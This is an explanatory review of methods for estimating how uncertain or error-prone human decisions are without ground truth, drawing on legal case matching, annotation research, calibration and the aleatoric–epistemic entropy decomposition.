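# Estimating the uncertainty of human decisions without an answer key

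## What a recorded decision leaves out

Most lawyers, radiologists, jurors and people who label data for machine learning leave a record only of what they decided. A file shows that a jury found the accused guilty or that a radiologist saw a tumour. It seldom shows how sure the person was (felt confidence), and it almost never shows how likely that person is to be wrong on a decision of that kind (error probability). Researchers in statistics, psychology and machine learning have tried to estimate both, often without knowing the correct answers.

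Legal case matching illustrates the problem. It means deciding whether two cases are similar enough for one to inform the judgment in the other, and much of the work is picking out the sentences that matter. For *Explainable Legal Case Matching via Inverse Optimal Transport-based Rationale Extraction*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2022) built ELAM, a dataset of 5,000 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. Legal experts gave every sentence one of four labels, stored as digits: 1 for a key circumstance, 2 for a constitutive element of the crime, 3 for a focus of dispute and 0 for none of these. One short case concerns a defendant named Zhou and a forged identity card, and the labels for its eight sentences are recorded as 1 0 0 0 2 2 2 0.

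In the fifth of those sentences, the court holds that Zhou's conduct amounted to the crime of forging identity documents. In the seventh, it considers his attitude and repentance and agrees to probation. The expert gave both sentences a 2. They may have decided on the fifth at once and hesitated over the seventh, since remorse has more to do with the punishment than with what makes the act a crime, but nobody can check this because the labels are the same. The experts also explained their decisions in their own words, but only on whether the two cases matched.

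The lawyer might also work with a model, which here means a machine classifier that gives a probability for each possible answer. In *Co-Matching*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied an arrangement in which a lawyer and a model both mark the key sentences of a case file and a program merges their marks. The example below shows four sentences with invented figures.

| Sentence | Lawyer's felt confidence that it is key | What the file stores | Model's probability that it is key |
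|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | key | 0.97 |
| B | 55% | key | 0.30 |
| C | 45% | not key | 0.60 |
| D | 2% | not key | 0.04 |

The lawyer felt almost the same about B and C but gave them opposite marks. A and B got the same mark, although the lawyer was certain about A and close to guessing on B. The model's column keeps all its gradations, but the lawyer's are in the second column, which the program is not given.

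### Why records hold categories

Some decisions must come out one way or the other because people have to act on them. A criminal court, for example, must either convict or acquit the accused. Scottish juries long had a third verdict, "not proven", but it acquitted the accused just as "not guilty" did, as STV News' *Scotland's not proven verdict abolished in all new trials* explains. The Scottish Parliament abolished it for all new criminal trials from 1 January 2026. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, Justice Secretary Angela Constance called the two remaining verdicts "unambiguous and clear" and objected that the third had no statutory definition and that many people misunderstood it. Even the old court records would therefore be a poor gauge of how much doubt a jury had. The same law raised the majority needed for a conviction to two-thirds of the 15 jurors,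 so a jury that votes ten to five to convict now returns the same verdict as one that votes unanimously to convict.

When a decision allows only two options, a person who insists on a third may still be recorded as choosing one of the two. Senator Arlen Specter tried to vote "not proven" on both articles at Bill Clinton's impeachment trial, but his votes were recorded as "not guilty", according to Boing Boing's *Scotland abolished its 300-year-old 'not proven' verdict*.

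In most labelling work, the available answers depend on how the form is designed. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the human ratings that developers use to check whether a language model can grade the output of other AI systems. A typical form asks whether a text is toxic, yes or no, and a rater who finds both answers reasonable must still tick one. The paper compares this with a form on which raters tick every option they find reasonable. The second form allows three responses (yes, no, or both), so the first loses information. Adding a "maybe" box would fix this if the instructions told raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. On a dataset of online comments, the usual way of checking picked a grading model that performed 34% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues picked after allowing for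 the missing option. The information lost isn't quite the same as doubt, though, because a rater can be entirely sure that both answers are reasonable.

Asking for more than a category also takes time. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), 248 people labeled small photographs. Each participant gave the most probable category and its probability, could do the same for a second category, and ticked the categories that the picture definitely did not show. The result is a soft label, which gives probabilities over the options instead of one choice. An annotator might put 70% on truck and 20% on automobile, and the program would spread the remaining 10% over the other categories. The corresponding hard label is "truck".

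Collins and colleagues' annotators took a median of 32 seconds to give a soft label, while annotators in an earlier project took about 1.8 seconds to give a hard label on the same images. Collins and colleagues got models of comparable quality from about 6 people per image, where the earlier project had used about 51. But at least in this form, the method took about twice as much annotator time per image, since 6 people at 32 seconds each come to 192 seconds and 51 people at 1.8 seconds each come to about 92. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the method's advantage is unclear once time is counted.

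Asking annotators a simpler question, without requiring them to give a number, may be enough to capture their uncertainty. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) showed people images of digits and asked them to answer yes, no or unsure for each digit from 0 to 9. In one of its two scoring schemes, an "unsure" counts half as much as a "yes", so an annotator who says yes to 4 and is unsure about 9 contributes two-thirds to 4 and one-third to 9. This method still requires ten answers per image, while a hard label requires one.

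Finally, researchers sometimes record doubt and then discard it. A clear example is *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), which released a large public collection of chest X-rays for training and testing diagnostic models. For 200 of the X-ray studies, three radiologists classified each possible finding as present, uncertain likely, uncertain unlikely or absent. The researchers then counted the first two answers as positive and the last two as negative, and took the majority answer as ground truth. Two radiologists who say "uncertain likely" and a third who says "absent" therefore produce the same entry as three who say "present". This practice is presumably so common because a single yes or no makes a model easy to score.

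A yes-or-no label can discard a lot of doubt. For the much larger training set, Irvin and colleagues wrote a program that read the radiologists' written reports and kept an "uncertain" label where the wording was uncertain. For consolidation, a finding in which fluid or other matter fills part of the lung, 12.8% of the studies were labeled uncertain and only 6.8% positive. Some of the uncertain labels reflect vague phrasing rather than the radiologist's hesitation, and the label does not separate the two.

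In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the CheXpert test set, in which five radiologists had read each of 500 X-rays, and compared the majority answer with the readings of three other radiologists. The three matched the majority about 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous, but only about 63% of the time when the five had split three to two, where random guessing would give 50%. The answer key records both kinds of case as a plain yes or no, so a radiologist can be marked wrong on a three-to-two case for giving the same answer as two of the original five.

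Keeping the full tally of votes would help, but hard labels still don't record how confident each annotator felt. Collins and colleagues give the extreme case, in which every annotator is 51% sure of one category and 49% sure of another. All of them choose the first, so the tally looks unanimous.

### Weighing a mark against a probability

The loss matters when someone wants to combine the person's answer with another source of evidence. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) gives an example from image recognition. A person looks at a distorted photograph of a bear and answers "dog", while a model gives "bear" a probability of 0.86. A program combining the two answers does not have the correct label, and it has no probability for the person's answer to compare with the model's 0.86.

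The program could hold a weighted vote between the person and the model, but Kerrigan and colleagues point out that with only two voters, the vote can never be more accurate than the better one. When the two agree, the weights make no difference, and when they disagree, the one with the larger weight always wins. The program therefore either trusts the person fully or ignores them. Full trust is a common default. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) observes that active learning, a technique in which a program chooses the examples it most needs a human to label, traditionally assumes a single annotator who is always right. Following the person unless the model is more than 90% sure also requires a guess at how often the person is wrong, with no data to support it.

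The model's probabilities also need checking. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be true. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Kerrigan and colleagues corrected for this, which lowered the model's probability for "bear" from 0.86 to 0.78. They then combined this with the person's answer, "dog", using an estimate of how often people give each wrong answer. The probability fell to 0.74, so "bear" was still the most likely answer. Over the whole set of distorted photographs, the people were wrong 10.0% of the time, the model 11.1%, and the combination 6.6%. This large improvement came from knowing something about the people's mistakes, even though the record had no confidence ratings.

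People, like models, can be miscalibrated. A lawyer who says "80% sure" on each of a hundred sentences and is right on sixty is overconfident, and a program that used the 80% figure without correcting it would give those decisions too much weight.

### Counting errors

We could calculate the lawyer's error rate if we had ground truth, meaning the correct answer to a case, where one exists and someone has established it. Huang and colleagues note in a footnote that the error rate would then be the percentage of the person's decisions that were wrong.

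A single percentage is a little too coarse, because missing a key sentence and marking an irrelevant one are different mistakes. The usual tool is a confusion matrix, a table showing how likely the person is to give each possible answer, depending on the true answer. Suppose a lawyer has marked 100 sentences, and someone has established that 40 of them are key.

| True answer | Lawyer marks "key" | Lawyer marks "not key" |
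|---|---|---|
| Key (40 sentences) | 36, or 0.90 | 4, or 0.10 |
| Not key (60 sentences) | 3, or 0.05 | 57, or 0.95 |

The probabilities in each row add up to 1. The lawyer made 7 errors in all, including 3 among the 39 sentences marked "key", so the error probability of a "key" mark is about 8%. That figure depends on the mix of sentences as well as on the lawyer. If only 10 of 100 sentences were key, the same rates would give 9 correct "key" marks and 4 or 5 mistaken ones, and a third of the "key" marks would be wrong. The matrix describes the lawyer's habits, so finding the error probability of a particular mark also requires knowing how common each true answer is, or having a model's probability for that sentence.

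Huang and colleagues simulated the lawyers in their experiments. They took the existing expert labels, from ELAM and a second dataset, as ground truth and created a lawyer by switching a random 10% of the key sentences to "not key". Such a lawyer marks true key sentences correctly with probability 0.90 and never marks an irrelevant sentence as key, so only the "not key" marks are in doubt. Real lawyers presumably err in both directions. For ELAM, the ground truth itself consists of the digits that Yu and colleagues' experts recorded, without any indication of how sure the experts were of each one.

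Huang and colleagues name two shortages that make the problem hard once such a system is in use. First, when a lawyer opens a new pair of cases, nobody has established the right label for any sentence, so there is nothing to count errors against. Second, the lawyer has made very few decisions in the system. With ELAM's four labels, a confusion matrix has sixteen entries, but Zhou's case has only eight sentences, and none of them is a focus of dispute. Even with a perfect answer key, a lawyer who had marked only that case would have left no evidence of how they label sentences that are.

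Having only a few decisions matters less when the correct answers are available. Kerrigan and colleagues found that as few as ten labelled examples could be enough to combine a person's answers with a model's on their image tasks. They needed so few partly because they started by assuming that people are mostly right, then used the examples to adjust that assumption. Without an answer key, the ten examples would not directly show which of the person's answers were mistakes.

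More decisions have to come from elsewhere, usually from other people or older cases. Huang and colleagues' method, ProtoEM, borrows error rates from clusters of similar past decisions by many lawyers. Borrowing in this way means assuming that the current lawyer errs much as earlier lawyers did on similar sentences, and a handful of marks from that lawyer isn't enough to test the assumption.

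## What the uncertainty of a decision can mean

Huang and colleagues call the error rates that ProtoEM estimates "human decision uncertainty". Other researchers use "uncertainty" to mean a feeling of doubt, answers that change from one day to the next, or the randomness of an event. *Psychological uncertainty in human experience and behavior* (Franssen, Verstegen and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the psychological literature in which two raters read 1,106 titles and abstracts and separately judged whether each study concerned uncertainty as people experience it. The raters agreed on 60% of them, with a kappa of 0.36, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Franssen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the word's many meanings.

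### Four quantities under one name

Four of these meanings matter to someone judging how far to rely on a recorded decision. The first is the person's felt confidence, which researchers usually measure by asking them. The second is error probability, the chance that the decision is wrong. The third is inconsistency, or how often the person's answer changes when they see the same case again. The fourth is an observer's uncertainty about their own estimate of any of the other three.

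Suppose three lawyers each mark the same 100 sentences as key or not key, then mark them again a month later without seeing their earlier marks.

| Lawyer | Average felt confidence | Sentences marked differently the second time | Wrong marks, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn | 95% | 2 | 80 |
| Berg | 60% | 2 | 6 |
| Cole | 95% | 40 | 44 |

Ahn may have learned a wrong rule, for instance that remorse is part of what makes an act a crime, and applied it confidently both times. Berg hesitates over almost everything but is almost always right. Cole feels as sure as Ahn, but Cole's standard for "key" shifts from month to month.

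When each sentence has one right label and there are only two labels, inconsistency sets a minimum for the error rate, because a lawyer who changes a mark was wrong one of the two times. Cole's 40 changes therefore account for 40 of the 44 wrong marks. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, as Ahn shows. When a case has no single right answer, inconsistency need not involve any error. A rater who thinks a comment could reasonably be called either toxic or not toxic can tick "yes" on Monday and "no" on Friday without making a mistake.

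The observer's doubt depends mainly on how much evidence there is. If someone checks ten of a lawyer's marks and finds one wrong, the estimated error probability is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. With 100 wrong marks out of 1,000, the estimate is still 10%, but the interval narrows to 8% to 12%. An observer can also be quite sure that a lawyer is unreliable, since 400 wrong marks out of 1,000 give an interval of 37% to 43%. Without an answer key, the observer must also consider whether the assumptions that replace it are true, and a larger sample does not settle that.

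People can also be observers of their own decisions. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, give the example of someone who says "I am 90% sure that the capital of Turkey is Ankara", which may express how strongly the person believes it. Someone who instead says there is a 90% chance that they answered correctly may be thinking of how often they are right when they feel that sure. The two figures can differ. Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, cite several studies in which people were overconfident about their individual answers to general knowledge questions but, when asked afterwards, underestimated how many they had got right.

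### Missing knowledge and chance

Psychologists and statisticians also divide uncertainty by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more knowledge could reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty, usually called aleatoric in machine-learning papers, is uncertainty that someone attributes to chance and that more knowledge would not remove.

Fox and Ülkümen illustrate the difference with the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. President Obama put the odds that bin Laden was there at 55 to 45. Bin Laden was either there or not, so this doubt was epistemic. Obama also worried that the raid might fail through bad luck, such as faulty equipment. If the same mission could be run many times, it would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so this doubt was largely aleatory.

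Even young children seem to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Fox and Ülkümen describe an experiment by Robinson and colleagues in which children aged four to six had to catch a block that would come through an orange door or a green door, depending on its colour. When the block had not been drawn yet, most children put a tray under each door. When the experimenter had already drawn it but kept it hidden, most put a tray under only one, although they knew no more about its colour.

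Fox and Ülkümen treat epistemic and aleatory uncertainty as separate dimensions, so one judgment can involve both. They propose measuring aleatory uncertainty by how evenly a person spreads probability over the outcomes, and epistemic uncertainty by how knowledgeable the person feels. A 50% judgment can mean either that the person knows nothing or that they know the odds are even. Fox and Ülkümen also stress that the division is subjective. One lawyer may think that a careful enough reading would settle whether a sentence is key, while another may think that a panel of experts could as easily have reached the opposite decision.

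Much of the evidence that people make this distinction comes from language. In six studies, Ülkümen and colleagues tested whether English speakers use "sure", "confident" and "certain" for epistemic uncertainty and "chance", "likely" and "probability" for aleatory uncertainty. They first collected 965 statements of uncertainty from two years of the *New York Times*. The chance words appeared in 71% of the statements about future events but only 45% of those about past events, which are in principle knowable. These words also appeared in 94% of the statements based on calculation or logic, and 51% of those based on intuition or on no stated source.

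When 154 students chose whether "% sure" or "% chance" was the more natural wording for a range of events, they chose "sure" slightly more often for events they rated as more knowable, by about 3 percentage points for each step on a seven-point scale. They also chose "sure" for 62% of the events they thought more likely than not, and "chance" for 68% of the others. In a smaller study of 40 students, those who felt more in control of their lives chose "sure" more often for events that concerned themselves, but not reliably for events in the wider world.

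Listeners noticed the difference too. Other students read pairs of statements, such as "I am 70% sure I'll win the poker tournament" and its "70% chance" counterpart, and decided which speaker was thinking about their own skill and which about the skill of all the players. Their answers matched the prediction on an average of 7.8 out of 10 items, where guessing would give 5. When 374 online participants completed sentences that began with either form, the "sure" openings also led them to write about events that they rated as more knowable and less random. Judges who had not seen the openings gave similar ratings.

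The last study is the most relevant to measurement because it shows that people can give similar answers on average to two forms of a question while relying on different evidence. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students how probable it was that a friend, Tom, had worn a cap the day before. Each student read that they had either a vague or a clear impression of seeing him in it, and that he wore one either a few times a week or almost every day. Those who filled in "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the impression, and those who filled in "there is a __% chance" gave more weight to Tom's habits. The two groups' average answers did not differ significantly.

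These results suggest that people can draw the distinction, but not that they can say how much of their doubt is of each kind. Lob and Frey tested this in *Modeling the Subjective Perception of Uncertainty* (2024) by giving 185 participants investment scenarios and lotteries in which each kind of uncertainty was set low or high. When either kind was high, participants reported more of both. Lob and Frey describe the two perceptions as strongly correlated and report that trying out the options before choosing reduced both.

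This seems to conflict with the 154 students' ratings, in which knowability and randomness were not significantly correlated for most events, but the questions differed. Ülkümen and colleagues asked what kind of event it was, such as whether anyone could in principle know the outcome in advance. Lob and Frey asked how much uncertainty of each kind the situation contained. A lawyer could probably answer the first question about a sentence, but their answer to the second would be hard to trust.

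### Splitting the entropy of repeated answers

Machine-learning researchers try to separate the two kinds by calculation. They start from entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability is spread over the possible answers. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit at 50/50, about 0.47 bits at 90/10, and 0 when one answer has all the probability. Researchers then obtain several sets of probabilities for the same case, often by training the same kind of model several times from different random starting points. They average the probabilities and split the entropy of the average:

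total entropy = average entropy of the single answers + remainder.

Researchers usually call the average entropy aleatoric and the remainder epistemic. They treat each trained model as a hypothesis that fits the data. If the models give different predictions, the data have not settled which hypothesis is right, and more data might. If they all predict 50/50, the remainder is zero. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising the split in 2018 and Smith and Gal with popularising it the same year. The remainder is also called mutual information, because it measures how much the answer would reveal about which model is right.

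The same arithmetic works for a person who sees a case several times. Suppose the right answer to a case is B, and three people each see the case four times and give a probability for answer A each time.

| Person | Probability given to A | Total entropy | Average entropy ("aleatoric") | Remainder ("epistemic") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Emil | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
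| Faye | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Faye is wrong every time, but she is certain and consistent, so every entry in her row is zero. For Emil, the remainder measures inconsistency. This may have little to do with what he knows, since he could have known the same things on all four occasions and paid less attention on two.

Dina's row is the most misleading. She may know that cases like this one come out evenly, or she may know nothing about them, but her doubt counts as aleatoric under the formula either way. Senge, Bösner and colleagues describe the same ambiguity with a coin in *Reliable Classification*, an early use of the distinction in machine learning. The probability of heads is one half if we know the coin is fair, and also if every possible bias seems equally likely. They point out that the difference matters to a doctor, who can consult the literature or a colleague if the doubt comes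 from not knowing the disease.

Most records contain too few answers, or too little detail in each, for the calculation to mean much. If Dina has to choose A or B each time and picks each twice, her record becomes identical to Emil's, because a choice given without a probability has an entropy of zero and the remainder then contains all the doubt. If she sees the case only once, the remainder is zero whatever she answers, because the average of one answer is that answer. With three answers, the remainder is at most 0.92 bits, which it reaches when all three are certain and one contradicts the other two. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) analyses how the remainder depends on the number of samples when the answers come from a model.

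### The dispute over the decomposition

The formula can understate a person's ignorance even when all the rival hypotheses are available. If every possible bias of a coin seems equally likely, the total is 1 bit. About 0.72 bits of it count as aleatoric and only about 0.28 fall in the remainder, although the person knows nothing about the coin. The remainder would be a full bit if the person knew that the coin had either two heads or two tails, but not which, even though they would then know more about it. Mutual information is therefore not highest under complete ignorance, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists among several objections that researchers raised in 2023.

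That paper uses variance instead of entropy, which avoids the listed objections but does not help with the three people above. Dina and Emil both have a variance of 0.25, all of it aleatoric for Dina and epistemic for Emil, and Faye's variance is zero.

A second criticism concerns the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition can contradict the formula. In Young's example, a hidden coin toss fixes the answer to one question, but all the training examples concern another question, whose answers are unrelated coin tosses. The learner has one bit of doubt about the first question, and the formula puts all of it in the remainder, since anyone who knew the hidden toss would have no doubt left. More examples of the same kind never reduce this doubt, but a single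 answer to the first question removes it. Similarly, a trainee who read only theft judgments might never learn how courts treat remorse in forgery cases, though reading one forgery judgment might be enough to learn it.

Young also shows that disagreement among trained models can reflect how they were trained. One kind of training shrinks the disagreement to zero while real doubt remains. With another kind, the disagreement depends on the random starting values and a setting the engineer chose. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* cites a related finding by Fellaji and Pennerath that measured epistemic uncertainty became small as models grew larger, even with little training data.

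Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover everything researchers use them to describe. They distinguish how uncertain a model's predictions are, how far new data would reduce that uncertainty, how well the model performs and how widely the data vary. With limited data, they write, the average entropy only estimates the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and the estimate can be badly wrong.

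*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) includes a term that would have detected Faye's error. Alongside the remainder and the average entropy, it has a "grounding" term, which measures how far the averaged answer is from the truth. Measured as the sum of squared differences between the probabilities and the right answer, this distance is 2 for Faye and 0.5 each for Dina and Emil. The other two terms can be calculated from the answers alone, but the grounding term generally requires knowing the truth, so entropy cannot replace an answer key.

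Alamri and colleagues also trained models on an artificial problem whose true probabilities they knew. Very small neural networks stayed more uncertain than they should have been even with 20,000 examples, so their excess uncertainty looked aleatoric, but it disappeared with larger networks. A flexible network trained on only a few examples was overconfident, and more data made it both more uncertain and more accurate.

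Sale and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Alamri and colleagues, still defend the distinction, attributing these failures to particular formulas rather than to the distinction itself. They hold that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a stated setup, which specifies whether the learner may have more data, more details of each case or a richer model. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defends mutual information on more practical grounds, arguing that despite its drawbacks the measure has succeeded in choosing which examples to label next and in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

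Sale and colleagues' position seems right, and it suggests a test for Dina. If she reads the statute and moves from 50% to 95%, at least part of her earlier doubt was epistemic relative to the statute. If she reads everything relevant and stays at 50%, "aleatory" is a reasonable name for the doubt that remains. Asking her the same question four times cannot distinguish the two cases. The practical successes of mutual information don't help either, because they concern models, not people's repeated answers.

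### "Epistemic uncertainty" in legal case matching

Huang and colleagues say they want to estimate the "epistemic uncertainty of human decisions", by which they mean uncertainty from a lack of knowledge or information. ProtoEM actually estimates a confusion matrix for each cluster of similar sentences, and they checked those estimates against matrices counted from the true labels. The uncertainty it measures is therefore a probability of error. It doesn't include how sure a lawyer felt, a second judgment of the same sentence, or entropy.

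There is some reason to call this uncertainty epistemic. If a sentence has a true label, a lawyer who gets it wrong may lack knowledge that a colleague has. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people without legal training made many more errors than trained people, so training would probably prevent some errors. The program's uncertainty is also epistemic, because the lawyer's mark leaves the true label uncertain and establishing that label would remove the uncertainty.

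But a confusion matrix counts a slip of attention the same as a misunderstanding of the law. It can also show a very high error rate even when the decisions leave little doubt about the right answers. A lawyer who misread the form and swapped "key" and "not key" throughout would be wrong on every sentence, yet once the swap was known, a program could recover every right answer by reversing the labels.

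The experiments do not show that the errors come from missing knowledge. To simulate non-experts, Huang and colleagues raised the share of randomly switched key sentences from 10% to 50%. They describe the higher rate as a lack of legal knowledge, but no lawyer in the simulation knows more or less than another. Nothing about a sentence predicts whether the program will switch it, so on Fox and Ülkümen's account these errors are closer to aleatory. Justifying the label "epistemic" would require giving real lawyers more information or training and measuring how far their error rates fell.

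## Asking people how sure they are

The most direct way to learn how confident someone feels is to ask them. Researchers ask in several formats, and each needs its own assumptions to turn the answer into a probability.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest format is a confidence rating. The person decides, then picks a point on a scale such as 1 to 4 or 0 to 100. For yes-or-no decisions, Cha and Lee (2021), in *Human Uncertainty Inference via Deterministic Ensemble Neural Networks*, take a rating c between 0 and 1 and give the chosen answer a probability of

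1/2 + c/2.

The formula converts a confidence rating of 0 to a 50% chance of being right, 0.6 to 80% and 1 to 100%. It assumes that someone with no confidence is guessing and that every step up the scale adds the same amount, which may not be true of a particular lawyer. With an answer key, researchers can instead count how often a lawyer is right at each rating. If a lawyer is right on 70 of the 100 decisions they rated 3 out of 4, a 3 from that lawyer means a 70% chance of being right.

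A rating also doesn't show how likely the person thinks each of the other options is. With ELAM's four labels, a lawyer who is 70% sure of one label has not said how to divide the other 30% among the remaining three. A soft label includes this information because it gives every label a probability. If the lawyer gives two labels 90% between them and rules out a third, the method that Collins and colleagues preferred puts the remaining 10% on the fourth. They also tried ignoring what people had ruled out, which here would put 5% on each of the last two labels.

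When the answer is a quantity, researchers often ask for an interval. A lawyer might be 90% sure that a court will impose a sentence of between 10 and 20 months. To turn this interval into a probability that the sentence will exceed 18 months, researchers have to assume how the lawyer's belief is distributed. A bell curve centred on 15 months gives about 16%. Spreading the 90% evenly over the interval, with 5% on either side, gives 23%.

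Economists have also asked people how sure they are of decisions that depend on their own preferences. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), for example, Enke and Graeber asked people to value a lottery ticket and then say how certain they were, in percent, that its true value to them lay within a narrow range around their answer. Their "cognitive uncertainty" is 100% minus this figure. The figure is already a probability, but nobody else can check it, because only the participant could know what the ticket is worth to them. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with more cognitive uncertainty gave answers closer to the middle of the range of possible answers.

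Advice can change this kind of confidence. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants economic decisions from a set of 30. Some had correct answers and others depended on preferences. Participants who talked to an AI chatbot before deciding became more confident that they had made the best decision for them. On the tasks with correct answers, they also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, so their extra confidence had some basis. The tasks that depended on preferences had no answer key to check whether the extra confidence was justified.

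Even a truthful answer to a confidence question may not show how good the decision was. Chambers and colleagues compare three measures of how hard a choice is: how randomly people choose, how confident they are that they picked the better option, and how much they can expect to gain from choosing as they do. They prove that how two situations rank on any two of these measures does not generally determine how they rank on the third.

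A lawyer's marks could show the same gap. If missing a key sentence is much worse than marking an irrelevant one, a sensible lawyer will mark a sentence as key while thinking it probably isn't. Their confidence in the mark might be 30%, which Cha and Lee's formula cannot produce. Chambers and colleagues show that confidence and expected gain do go together when only being correct matters, and not how bad each mistake is.

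### Why honest reporting can pay

People may exaggerate their confidence to look competent, or understate it to avoid blame. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to do either, because people expect their best score when they report what they believe.

A common scoring rule uses squared error. The lawyer reports a probability r that a sentence is key. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the sentence is key and r² if it is not. Suppose the lawyer believes the probability is 70%. The table gives the lawyer's expected penalty for four possible reports, under this rule and under one that uses the absolute difference between the report and the truth.

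| Reported probability | Expected penalty, squared difference | Expected penalty, plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the squared rule, the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. For a belief p and a report r, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The lawyer controls only the second term, which is zero when r equals p. The plain difference rewards the lawyer for claiming to be certain, even though it looks just as fair.

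Under the squared rule, a report of 50% receives a penalty of 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, so a lawyer who dislikes risk may move their answers towards 50% if money depends on the score. The rule also rewards people for reporting their beliefs honestly, even if those beliefs are mistaken. Ahn, the lawyer from the earlier example who felt 95% sure and was wrong on 80 of 200 marks, would still report 95%. Chambers and colleagues say that most economics studies that ask about confidence offer no reward for honesty, and they cite a theoretical result by Pęski and Stewart that such rewards are hard to design.

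A larger obstacle is that nobody can calculate the penalty without ground truth. One substitute is to score each report against a colleague's mark or a panel's majority, but this rewards the lawyer for predicting the panel, including its mistakes.

Another approach is to ask people what others would say. Collins and colleagues asked their annotators to consider how 100 other workers might label each image. They compare this with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Prelec published in 2004, in which everyone gives their own answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 30% of lawyers mark a sentence as key and the typical prediction was 20%, those who marked it score well.

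The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A lawyer who believes the sentence is key will expect that answer to be more common than their colleagues predict. The method needs many people to answer the same question, and it assumes that they start from similar expectations and differ only in what they have noticed. Without an answer key, it can keep people from gaining by lying, but it does not show whether the honest answers are correct, and it cannot score a lawyer who works alone.

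### How well confidence matches accuracy

When researchers do have the answers, they usually check both calibration and resolution, which is how well the person separates cases that turn out differently. *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen, 2017) gives the example of someone who puts every baseball team's chance of winning at 50%. This person is well calibrated, but their forecasts are useless for telling one game from another.

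Good resolution can outweigh some miscalibration. Suppose half of all sentences are key. A lawyer who says 50% every time has an average squared penalty of 0.25. A second lawyer says 90% for half of the sentences, of which 80% are key, and 10% for the rest, of which 20% are key. The second lawyer is overconfident, but their average penalty is 0.17, because poor calibration adds 0.01 to the penalty while resolution reduces it by 0.09.

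Overconfidence is common, but its size depends on the format and difficulty of the question. Pavlovic and colleagues cite research in which people showed little general overconfidence on questions with two options but a great deal when they had to give numerical intervals. People are also most overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect. Someone might average 80% confidence on hard questions and get 60% right, then average 90% on easy ones and get 95% right. Lowering all of this person's confidence ratings to correct for overconfidence would make the ratings on the easy questions less accurate.

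Overconfidence also depends on the subject matter. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite studies that found more of it on trivia questions than on upcoming basketball games or other future events. They explain that the same impression of the evidence leads people to a more extreme probability when the outcome seems knowable (epistemic uncertainty) than when it seems to depend on chance (aleatory uncertainty). For example, someone who thinks one player is 25% stronger than another would probably give the stronger player a better chance of winning at chess than at poker, because luck matters more in poker.

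They first tested this on 75 basketball fans, who gave probabilities for three upcoming games. One group saw only the game in question, such as Chicago against Detroit on 21 March. The other group also saw two other dates on which the same teams would play, as a reminder that results vary. On average, the first group gave Chicago a 72% chance of winning and the second gave it 63%. Depending on the game, the first group's answers averaged 14 to 21 percentage points away from 50%, and the second group's averaged 9 to 15. Four larger studies supported the idea, and the effect was stronger among people who knew more about the subject.

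If the wording changes only how extreme the answers are, people should pick the right winner just as often. More extreme answers then tend to improve resolution and harm calibration, at least among people who are already overconfident. A lawyer who believes every sentence has one correct label may therefore report higher confidence than an equally accurate colleague who thinks experts could reasonably differ, so comparing their ratings would partly measure their views about law.

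### Confidence as an estimate of consistency

Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2022), in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate*, offer a more detailed account of where a confidence rating comes from. In their model, a person decides between two options by comparing an internal signal with a threshold. The signal varies from one occasion to the next, even for the same case, which is why people sometimes change their answers. Confidence depends on

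distance of the signal from the threshold ÷ the person's estimate of how much the signal varies.

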